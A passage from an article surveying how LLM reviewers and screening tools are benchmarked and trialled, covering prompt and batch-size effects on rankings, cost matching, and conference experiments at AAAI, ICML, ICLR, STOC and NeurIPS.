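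### How secure is Skepthical's lead?

Skepthical found the largest share of errors in astrophysics, 9.3 points more than GPT-5.5 with the long prompt. But GPT-5.5 did better in that field with a 471-word prompt, also written by Zubeldia and colleagues, that told it which four kinds of error to look for and gave brief examples. With this shorter prompt, it found 68.9% of the errors, 1.7 points fewer than Skepthical. In machine learning, GPT-5.5 was 4.4 points ahead of Skepthical with the long prompt and 0.6 points behind with the shorter one. The 1.7-point difference in astrophysics and both differences in machine learning were not significant.

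With the shorter instructions, GPT-5.5's false-alarm rate was 17.1% in astrophysics and 21.4% in machine learning, far above Skepthical's. In astrophysics the additional false alarms were mostly about mathematics, where the comparison isn't entirely fair because the benchmark checks reports with Skepthical's own mathematics module. If that module makes a systematic mistake, Skepthical's reports may pass a check that another system's correct reports would fail. An independent check of these reports would make the difference in false alarms more convincing.

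The detection scores have firmer evidence behind them, but little of it comes from people. One of the study's authors checked the decisions for one astrophysics paper without seeing the judges' verdicts or knowing which system had written each review, and agreed with the judges on 127 of 132. In the other five, the judges had credited a system with finding an error that the author thought it had missed. Nobody made a similar check of the false alarms. Skepthical's lead in astrophysics over GPT-5.5 with the long prompt also depends somewhat on the choice of judges. It falls from 9.3 points to 2.6 when Google's judge is excluded and ties count as misses.

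Skepthical also uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while each single-call system uses only one. Some of its advantage may come from combining models whose reviews raise different points, and a much simpler program could do that by merging three separate reviews.

### Matching the cost

Skepthical cost $2.41 per astrophysics paper version and took about 24 minutes, while a single call with the long prompt cost $0.55 on average and took about two minutes. For the price of one Skepthical review, a team could run four single calls and merge the results. Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a group of calls at equal cost, so Skepthical's gains may come partly from doing more work.

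The same problem affects the comparison of prompts in Claude Code. With the long prompt, the agent cost about $1.73 per paper, five times as much as with the short one. The 32.2-point gain is a fair estimate of the effect of changing the instructions, but the long prompt also made the agent do more work. To test whether the content of the instructions matters beyond the extra work, researchers could run the short prompt five times, merge the reports and compare the result with one run of the long prompt. Both conditions would need the same limit on the number of reports, since merging five runs also adds false alarms.

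Counting calls is a poor way to match the cost of different systems, because one call may cover a whole paper and another only a paragraph. *ScholarPeer* (2026) describes a reviewer that makes about 20 calls per paper: seven fixed ones, three to expand its literature search and ten to answer probing questions. It puts comparable agent systems at 5 to 10 calls and specially trained models at one. Dollar costs are easier to compare, though they depend on a company's prices as well as the amount of work. The TreeReview workflow, which works through a tree of questions, costs about $0.50 per paper with Qwen3.5-397B, according to *ProReviewer*. That is roughly the price of one long-prompt call in the other study.

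A better report would give each system's score at several budgets, along with the tokens, price and time. A reader could then see whether a multi-agent system is better at every budget, or only when the simpler system has a smaller budget.

### What prompts do to screening

In screening, changing the prompt often trades recall against precision. In *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses*, Adam, Abosabie and colleagues (2026) tested 515 prompts on four medical reviews with three models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large 2407. They ran each combination once on titles and once on abstracts, for 12,360 runs in total. All three models had long been superseded when the study appeared in April 2026.

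The prompts varied in length, in whether they drew attention to a paper's topic, methods or results, and in how much they revealed about the review. Length made practically no difference, but information about the review did:

| What the prompt revealed | Recall | Specificity | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.5% | 27.6% | 15.5% | 24.0% |
| That the papers were for a meta-analysis | 87.1% | 26.9% | 16.0% | 24.8% |
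| The review's title | 82.9% | 45.9% | 19.7% | 29.4% |
| The inclusion and exclusion criteria | 79.9% | 52.9% | 22.7% | 32.0% |

In the statistical analysis, stating the criteria raised F1 by 8.05 points and lowered recall by 4.67. Showing the models abstracts instead of titles raised recall by 6.04 points and lowered F1 by 3.67. The best model also depended on the metric, since Mistral Large had the highest average F1 and Llama 3 70B had the highest recall.

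The results from Adam and colleagues give reason to doubt their suggestion that shorter, more general prompts may be preferable for early screening, where recall matters most. The prompt with the highest recall, 98.8%, consisted of "You are a world-class clinical researcher" and instructions about the output format. It gave the model no information about the review's topic, and the model let through 91.3% of the irrelevant papers, so using this prompt would save hardly any work. The prompt with the best F1 stated the criteria and let through 33.9% of the irrelevant papers, but it found only 72.2% of the relevant ones, which loses too much evidence. A team that wants higher recall would probably do better to keep the criteria and lower the threshold, as Kataoka and colleagues did with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

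These results are less certain than the number of runs suggests, because all 12,360 runs used the same 702 records, of which 61 were relevant. The 95% interval for the gain in F1 from stating the criteria is only 7.68 to 8.41 points, but the gain on a fifth review could well fall outside that range. The study's "accuracy" is balanced accuracy, so it can't be compared with ordinary accuracy in other studies. The study tested every prompt with every model but analyzed one factor at a time, so it doesn't estimate whether stating the criteria helps some models more than others. SciLitBench gives some reason to think it does, since stating the criteria there mainly helped models that did badly without them.

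### Six models, five prompts

*Evaluating Prompting Strategies and Large Language Models in Systematic Literature Review Screening* (Han, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2025) reports results for every combination of model and prompt type. It tested six models on 1,376 records about automating literature reviews, 491 of them relevant. All five types of prompt included the screening criteria. Some also included worked examples, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or told the model to check and revise its answer. The averages below are calculated from the published results for each model.

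| Prompt | Average recall | Average precision | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.843 (Llama 4 Maverick) | 0.934 (GPT-4o) | 0.091 |
| With examples | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.897 (Llama 4 Maverick) | 0.927 (GPT-4o) | 0.030 |
| With reasoning | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.884 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 0.931 (GPT-4o) | 0.047 |
| With reasoning and examples | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.903 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 0.921 (DeepSeek V3) | 0.018 |
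| With reasoning and self-checking | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.733 (Llama 4 Maverick) | 0.888 (DeepSeek V3) | 0.155 |

The difference between the models depended on the prompt. With instructions only, GPT-4o's F1 was 0.091 higher than Llama 4 Maverick's. With reasoning and examples, both scored 0.918. Someone who tested only the first prompt would think Llama was much worse at screening.

Adding reasoning and examples to the instructions raised precision and lowered recall in all six models. The loss in recall ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.082 for GPT-4o mini. Asking models to check their own answers mostly produced more false inclusions, and GPT-4o mini's precision fell to 0.609.

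Cost also complicates the choice. GPT-4o prompted with instructions alone cost $1.43 per 1,000 abstracts. GPT-4o mini with examples cost $0.15, and its F1 was only 0.02 lower. Han and colleagues recommend a cheap model for the first pass and a stronger one for borderline cases, but did not test this workflow.

These scores are probably higher than they would be for most reviews. More than a third of the records were relevant, and many relevant abstracts contained obvious phrases such as "systematic review" and "automation". Han and colleagues acknowledge that these phrases may have given the models a shortcut. They also acknowledge that differences of less than 0.01 are often within the margin of error.

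### How many records in one prompt?

Screening records in groups is quicker than sending them one at a time, but it can change which model is best. In *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026) tested four models in July and August 2025 on 790 records, 93 of them relevant, from a Cochrane review of stem-cell treatment after heart attacks. They put between 1 and 790 records in each prompt and repeated every test ten times.

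Two of the models swapped places when the batch size doubled:

| Recall | 100 records per prompt | 200 records per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Testing models on one record at a time favors some over others, because the number of records per prompt affects each model differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst when it received records singly, with a recall of 0.85, whereas GPT-5 mini's recall fell to 0.48 with 400 records per prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro still found 98% of the relevant records when all 790 were in one prompt, while GPT-5 could not return a usable answer for 400. A test that used only single records would have shown Gemini 2.5 Flash at its worst and missed GPT-5 mini's drop in recall at 400 records.

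For the two OpenAI models, specificity changed less than recall. GPT-5's specificity stayed between 0.98 and 0.99 at every batch size it could handle. GPT-5 mini's was at least 0.96 up to 200 records and then fell to 0.92 at 400, so its loss of recall was not accompanied by fewer false inclusions.

The exact figures apply to one review. At 100 records per prompt, Fagerberg and colleagues report a recall of 1.00 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an interval of 1.00 to 1.00, but that interval describes variation between runs on the same records. Finding all 93 relevant records is still consistent with a recall of 96% on similar material. The records were also in the same order in every run, so the study can't separate the effect of batch size from the effect of which records were batched together. Two human reviewers reconsidered a label when all ten single-record runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 contradicted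 it, and they could see the models' decisions. They changed five labels from include to exclude, which may slightly favour those two models.

### The case for one fixed prompt

If prompts and batches can change the ranking, a benchmark maker has to decide which ones to use. One position is to give every model exactly the same workflow. Any effect the workflow has on all models equally then cancels out when they are compared, nobody can give a favourite model extra tuning, and other researchers can easily repeat the test when a new model appears. For coding, *Model or Scaffold?* recommends a variant in which every new model also runs in one simple reference scaffold.

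*Agent psychometrics* (2026) used runs in many scaffolds to estimate the part of each agent's ability that came from its model. The estimates correlated at 0.974 with results from a single reference scaffold. But close agreement was likely because each model had run in only about three scaffolds on average, including the reference scaffold.

A fixed prompt may suit some models better than others. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) found that more structured prompts raised scores by an average of 6% and changed the rankings on five of seven benchmarks. *Position* (2025) tested seven small models and found that natural rewording of the questions could also change how the models ranked. SESR-Eval found only small differences between its larger models under one prompt, but another prompt might have produced bigger differences.

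Testing every model with the same set of prompts, chosen in advance, would address much of this objection. The benchmark could then report each model's average score, its range and how often it came first. In the study by Han and colleagues, GPT-4o had the highest F1 with three of the five prompts and DeepSeek V3 with the other two. This breakdown is more informative than either model's best score.

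### The case for testing each model at its best

People who use a model seriously will adjust the prompt to suit it, so it seems unfair to reject a model for doing badly with instructions written for another. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) reports that optimising the prompt for each model significantly changed the rankings and the final choice of model, and it recommends doing this in any evaluation meant to guide application development. The evidence is limited because the study used only two optimisation methods, did not repeat the runs, and concealed the models' names.

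Testing models at their best is fair only if every model gets the same opportunity. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) simulated unequal treatment using embedding models, which turn text into numbers for tasks such as search. Giving one model its best prompt while the others kept their defaults changed the rankings meaningfully. A developer could produce the same effect by spending more time on prompts for its own model than for its competitors'.

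A fair comparison would set common limits on the number of prompts, the price and the staff time. It would also choose the prompts on one set of records and measure the results on another, because the prompt that scores best out of many on a small test owes part of its score to chance. Adam and colleagues tried 515 prompts and selected the best one using the same 61 relevant papers on which they reported its score. The top scores in the study by Han and colleagues have the same problem. In that study, the gap between the highest and lowest F1 is 0.031 when each model gets its best prompt, compared with 0.091 under plain instructions.

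### The case for testing only complete workflows

When an editor or review team uses a model, someone still has to write the criteria, decide what to do with doubtful cases and check at least some of the output. On this view, the result that matters is the one the people and the software produce together. A model with many false alarms may be usable if an expert can dismiss them in seconds, and a more accurate model may add little if it misses the same papers as the person working with it.

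Human screening shows how much the workflow can matter. Adam and colleagues cite a 2020 trial in which single reviewers found 86.6% of the relevant studies when screening abstracts, and pairs found 97.5%. How much a pair finds depends on how often both reviewers miss the same study, which can't be determined by measuring reviewers individually.

Fagerberg and colleagues propose testing a workflow in which several LLMs do the first screening and people check 5% to 10% of the exclusions. A complete test would show whether this check is worth the time. Suppose the models reject 700 records, five of them relevant. A person who checks 70 of them at random will find an average of 0.5 relevant records. The check may reveal a serious problem with the screening, but by itself it will rarely recover much of the lost evidence.

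A test of a complete workflow can't show by itself why one team did better than another. The cause could be the model, the prompt, the reviewers' experience or the time they spent. Such tests also cost more, and a team that later changes the model can't assume that the result still holds.

### What a report has to disclose

The disagreement is partly about different questions, so the right test depends on what the reader wants to know:

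| Test | Question it answers | What its report must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompt for every model | What would happen if one model replaced another in this workflow? | The full prompt, how it was chosen, and whether the developers tried it on any of the tested models first |
| Each model at its best | Which model does best after equal tuning? | The tuning budget, every prompt tried, the records used for tuning, and the score before tuning |
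| The complete workflow | What will a team get, and at what cost? | The people's experience, instructions and time, what they checked, and which decisions they changed |

Testing a model with several fixed prompts is the better default for supporting a claim about its reviewing ability, because the results show how much the claim depends on the prompts' wording. A test of the complete workflow is more relevant to someone deciding whether to buy it, even if nobody can tell which part produced the results.

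All three kinds of report should also give the exact model version and date, the reasoning effort, the number of records per prompt, the number of calls, and any voting or thresholds. They should list both the tools available to the system and the ones it used, since these can differ. Claude Code with the short prompt, for example, had a Python interpreter but wrote no scripts. Reports should also include failed runs. Fagerberg and colleagues left out runs that still had the wrong format after three attempts, which they admit may have made some models look slightly better near their limits.

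Publishing the individual decisions would let other researchers recalculate the scores or add a new model to the comparison later. They may not be able to repeat the original runs. OpenAI removed o3 and GPT-4.1, the models Fagerberg and colleagues had started with, from its chat interface during their two months of testing.

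## Do benchmark results carry over to live reviewing?

A benchmark can show that an AI reviewer identifies an error, but not whether an author or reviewer in a live review would notice the comment among many others, believe it and act on it. Since 2024, several computer-science conferences have tried AI tools on real submissions, and the evidence from these trials ranges from voluntary surveys to randomised experiments.

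### The AAAI-26 pilot

At AAAI-26, whose review process ran from August to November 2025, Biswas and colleagues gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. Their multi-stage system used GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, finished all the reviews in less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. The AI review did not replace any human reviewer, but senior committee members could use it when deciding which papers to promote to the second phase, and authors whose papers were promoted could reply to it.

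A second model, o4-mini, checked every review for problems such as offensive language and clues to the authors' identities, and people inspected whatever it flagged. The researchers also checked the 1,356 citations in a sample of 100 reviews and found one mistake, a real paper credited to the wrong venue.

They then tested the same system on 783 errors that GPT-5.4 had planted in 120 papers from the previous year's conference. The errors fell into five categories that match the system's five stages. The baseline was a review written from a single prompt.

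| Type of planted error | Single prompt | Matching stage alone | Final review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story (problem, claims and contribution) | 35.3% | 66.7% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 41.6% | 52.0% | 56.6% |
| Evaluations | 51.6% | 67.3% | 75.5% |
| Correctness | 61.1% | 69.4% | 76.4% |
| Significance | 26.0% | 53.2% | 44.8% |
| All | 42.9% | 61.4% | 63.9% |

The full system found 21 percentage points more of the errors than the single prompt. It also made at least eight model calls per paper and could run code and search the web, so the gain may come from the extra calls and tools as much as from the division into stages. The test measures only recall, so it doesn't show how many false alarms came with the detections.

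The correctness row is the most trustworthy, because two human checkers both accepted six of the seven correctness errors they sampled, but only three of seven each for presentation and significance. Many of the remaining alterations in those two categories are probably too minor for a good reviewer to mention.

The final review also named fewer significance errors than the significance stage had found, so the system lost some of them while compiling its findings. Conference participants noticed a similar weakness. In the 320 usable written comments, the most common complaint about the AI reviews was poor judgement of a paper's novelty, significance and impact.

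### What 5,834 survey responses can show

Authors and committee members could fill in a questionnaire about any review they saw, human or AI. They rated their agreement with statements about it on a five-point scale from −2 to 2. These are the differences between the average ratings:

| Statement about the review | AI minus human |
|---|---|
| Accurately identified technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raised points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
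| Gave useful suggestions on presentation | +0.54 |
| Gave useful suggestions on research design | +0.49 |
| Was thorough | +0.48 |
| Made suggestions that were wrong or unhelpful | +0.11 |
| Made technical errors itself | +0.22 |
| Overemphasised minor issues | +0.38 |

The last three differences count against the AI reviews. Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not.

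The planted-error test compares the system with a simpler AI reviewer, while the survey compares it with people. Both suggest that the system is good at technical criticism, but survey respondents who agreed that a review "accurately identified technical errors" may not have checked every error it reported.

Respondents also knew which reviews came from an AI. Before the pilot, 57.8% had expected AI reviews to be useful, and expectations tend to influence people's judgments. Authors had another reason to prefer the AI review, since only the human reviews contained scores that could get their paper rejected. They favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

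Participation was voluntary, so people with strong opinions were probably more likely to respond. Only 2,009 of the 5,834 responses concerned AI reviews. Even if each described a different paper, they would cover less than 9% of the AI reviews.

The pooled differences have a further problem. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors are harsher judges than committee members, this mix alone makes the AI reviews look better. The following ratings are invented, but the bottom row uses the survey's real mix of respondents:

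| | AI reviews | Human reviews | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Committee members | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Everyone | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.55 |

Here the overall difference is larger than the difference in either group. The real distortion could be smaller or go the other way, so the separate results for authors and committee members are safer to use than the pooled +0.67.

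Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not. An AI reviewer with high recall may therefore not change many decisions, since even a correct review can simply confirm what the reader already thought. The pilot can't show how many decisions the AI reviews changed, because every paper received one and there was no comparison group.

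Hiding where the reviews came from removes one of these problems. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 reviews by well-paid human experts of 124 draft papers. GPT-5.5 judged all the pairs blind, and former journal editors judged a sample. The AI reviews won on every criterion and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. This is stronger evidence about the quality of the text than AAAI's ratings. However, the human reviewers were advising authors on drafts, not deciding what to publish, and the study did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers.

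### Authors try the Paper Assistant Tool

In November 2025 and January 2026, Jayaram and colleagues offered Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) to authors preparing submissions to STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, and to ICML. PAT reviewed over 4,700 papers, once each. Only the authors saw the results, and they could act on criticisms before anyone else saw the paper. PAT ran on an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, but the 89.7% recall on part of SPOT came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that score does not measure the tool these authors used.

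| Authors' answers | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use PAT again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Feedback very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Feedback mostly or fully grounded in fact | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| PAT found a substantive gap in the theory | 11.6% | 35.4% |
| Ran new experiments because of PAT | – | 31% |

A gap counted as substantive if it took more than an hour to fix. One STOC author, Vijay Vazirani, reported that PAT found a subtle but fatal bug in an algorithm, which was fixed before the deadline. Such cases are good evidence that PAT can find errors that matter, because the authors know their own proofs and had to fix the errors themselves.

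The percentages are harder to interpret. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues explain in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that the 35.4% is a share only of authors whose papers contained theory, and the 31% only of those whose papers had experimental results. They also report 869 responses instead of 733, and say that 73.3% found the feedback very or mostly helpful, not 90.7%. Neither account explains these differences. The program included about 4,500 ICML papers, so even 869 responses would cover no more than a fifth of them, and authors whom PAT had helped may have been more likely to reply.

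There was also no comparison group, and some authors would have found the same gaps without help, since they reread their papers closely in the last days before a deadline. Jayaram and colleagues suggest that the higher rate at ICML might mean its papers contain more faulty theory, but they had also changed the tool between the two trials.

More than a third of ICML respondents and 44% of STOC respondents did not describe the feedback as mostly grounded, yet nearly all of them would use PAT again. An author can often dismiss a false alarm about a familiar proof in a minute, and finding one real error may justify spending many such minutes. A reviewer who doesn't know the proof would need longer and might believe the false alarm. The same precision could therefore be acceptable in a tool for authors but harmful in one for reviewers.

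### What random assignment adds

When authors choose whether to use a tool, users may differ from non-users in experience, care or the state of their papers. Random assignment makes the two groups alike except by chance, so a large enough difference afterwards can be attributed to the tool. It also provides the comparison group that the AAAI and PAT trials lacked.

Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe such an experiment at ICLR 2025 in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025). They randomly divided papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were eligible for feedback. About an hour after a reviewer submitted an eligible review, a system that made five calls to Claude Sonnet 3.5 sent the reviewer private suggestions. It prompted reviewers to make vague comments specific, pointed to passages that might answer their questions, and flagged unprofessional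 remarks. It did not add criticisms of its own, and reviewers could ignore its suggestions.

Reviewers later revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of the 22,364 in the control group. This comparison leaves out 3,521 reviews that were selected for feedback but received none, mostly because the system classified them as not needing it. Counting all of these as unrevised lowers the 26.6% to 22.4%, still more than double the control rate.

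Two AI researchers then compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues had picked only reviews where the reviewer adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the result shows improvement only when reviewers took most of the advice. Most reviewers took none, and across the whole experiment they adopted about 12,200 of 69,836 suggestions, or 17.5%.

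The effects on later stages of review were small. Authors' replies were 6% longer when the reviewer had been selected to receive feedback. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. Given the group sizes, the 95% confidence interval for this difference is about −0.3 to 3.3 percentage points, so the experiment rules out a large effect on acceptance but not a modest one.

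This study tested whether an LLM can make reviews clearer. The system rarely commented on misunderstandings, because to do so it had to quote a passage that proved the reviewer wrong. In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed reviewers who had taken part. The reviewers welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their authority to judge the paper. Reviewers may therefore resist an AI tool that corrects their reasoning more than one that asks for detail, even if the correction is right.

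### Allowing or banning LLMs at ICML 2026

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment comparing a complete ban on LLMs with a policy that let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge the work. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, a randomly chosen tenth went to reviewers working under the ban.

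| | LLMs banned | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average review length, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Area chairs' quality rating (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Only the last two differences are statistically significant. Adjusting for length halved the difference in quality ratings, from 0.08 to 0.04. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had padded without adding useful information. The 89% preference at ICLR may also partly reflect length, since the revised reviews tended to be longer.

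The researchers also randomised individual reviewers, and 940 papers had at least one review from each group. The groups' average scores differed by only 0.002 points, with an interval from −0.067 to 0.071.

It would be wrong to conclude that using an LLM has no effect, because many reviewers ignored the rules. In a voluntary survey, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM, compared with 91.5% of those allowed to. If the policy affects scores only by changing who uses an LLM, then

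effect of the policy = effect of LLM use × difference in use

The difference in LLM use between the two groups was 69 percentage points according to the survey, so LLM use could have raised scores by at most about 0.10 points (0.071/0.69). But an AI-text detector classed 48.2% of reviews as human-written in the group randomised to the ban, and 35.4% in the other group. If that gap of 12.8 percentage points is the real difference in use, LLM use could have raised scores by as much as 0.55 points. The detector can mistake polished human writing for AI text, and survey respondents may not admit to breaking rules, so neither figure is reliable.

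The permitted uses also exclude most of what peer-review benchmarks test. Reviewers were not supposed to ask an LLM for a paper's weaknesses, though 36.5% of those under the looser policy reported at least one forbidden use. The near-zero effect on decisions is evidence about the two policies, but it is only weak evidence of what would happen if reviewers openly used an LLM that was good at finding errors.

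### Three conditions at NeurIPS 2026

NeurIPS designed an experiment that comes closer to answering that question. For each paper, it randomly assigns a participating reviewer to one of three conditions: no assistance, free use of an LLM built into the reviewing website, or use of the same LLM with structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing the condition. NeurIPS doesn't appear to have announced any results yet.

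Comparing the two assisted conditions will show whether guidance changes the value of the tool. Benchmarks of automatic reviewers can't test this. The website also records every exchange with the LLM, so researchers can see who used it and how. They can't see whether an unassisted reviewer used a chatbot outside the website, and the ICML results suggest that some will. Because one reviewer may work under different conditions on different papers, habits learned with the tool could also carry over to unassisted reviews. Both problems would make the tool's effect look smaller than it is.

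The area chairs' assessments may favour long reviews, as they did at ICML, and don't directly show whether assisted reviewers find more errors. Adding papers with known flaws would connect the experiment to the benchmarks. Kim and colleagues mention one precedent, a conference experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted. With a detection rate that low, even an unreliable AI assistant could make a measurable difference if reviewers believed it.

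### Screening an unfinished review

Most screening benchmarks test models on finished reviews, but Zabaleta and Lin built SciLitBench while working on a review of their own. Their combination of models had perfect recall in the test they used to choose it, but only about 92% on the rest of the search results. If reading a record takes 89 seconds, as cited earlier, skipping the records it rejected saved about 910 hours, or roughly six hours for each relevant paper it is estimated to have missed. Hours saved per missed paper is a rough figure, but it describes the trade-off more usefully than recall alone.

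A review team can test a tool on its own records before relying on it. The team would label a random sample by hand, choose the prompt and threshold using one part of the sample, and measure recall on the rest, much as Thomas and colleagues did for Cochrane's trial classifier. Few single reviews have enough relevant papers for this. If 2% of the records are relevant, the team would have to label about 3,600 to find the 72 relevant papers needed to confirm a recall of 95%. If the search returned 4,000 records, that would be nearly all of the screening. A smaller sample can still reveal a serious fault, such as misapplying a screening criterion.

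Such a test doesn't measure how far people rely on the tool. If a screener sees the model's verdict first, a wrong exclusion may look reasonable, and two people who both see it may make the same mistake. A team could measure this by showing the verdict for a random half of the records and hiding it for the other half. Two people who had seen no verdicts would then screen every record again. If the original screeners wrongly excluded more papers when they could see the verdict, the tool would be making their screening worse, even if its own recall was high.
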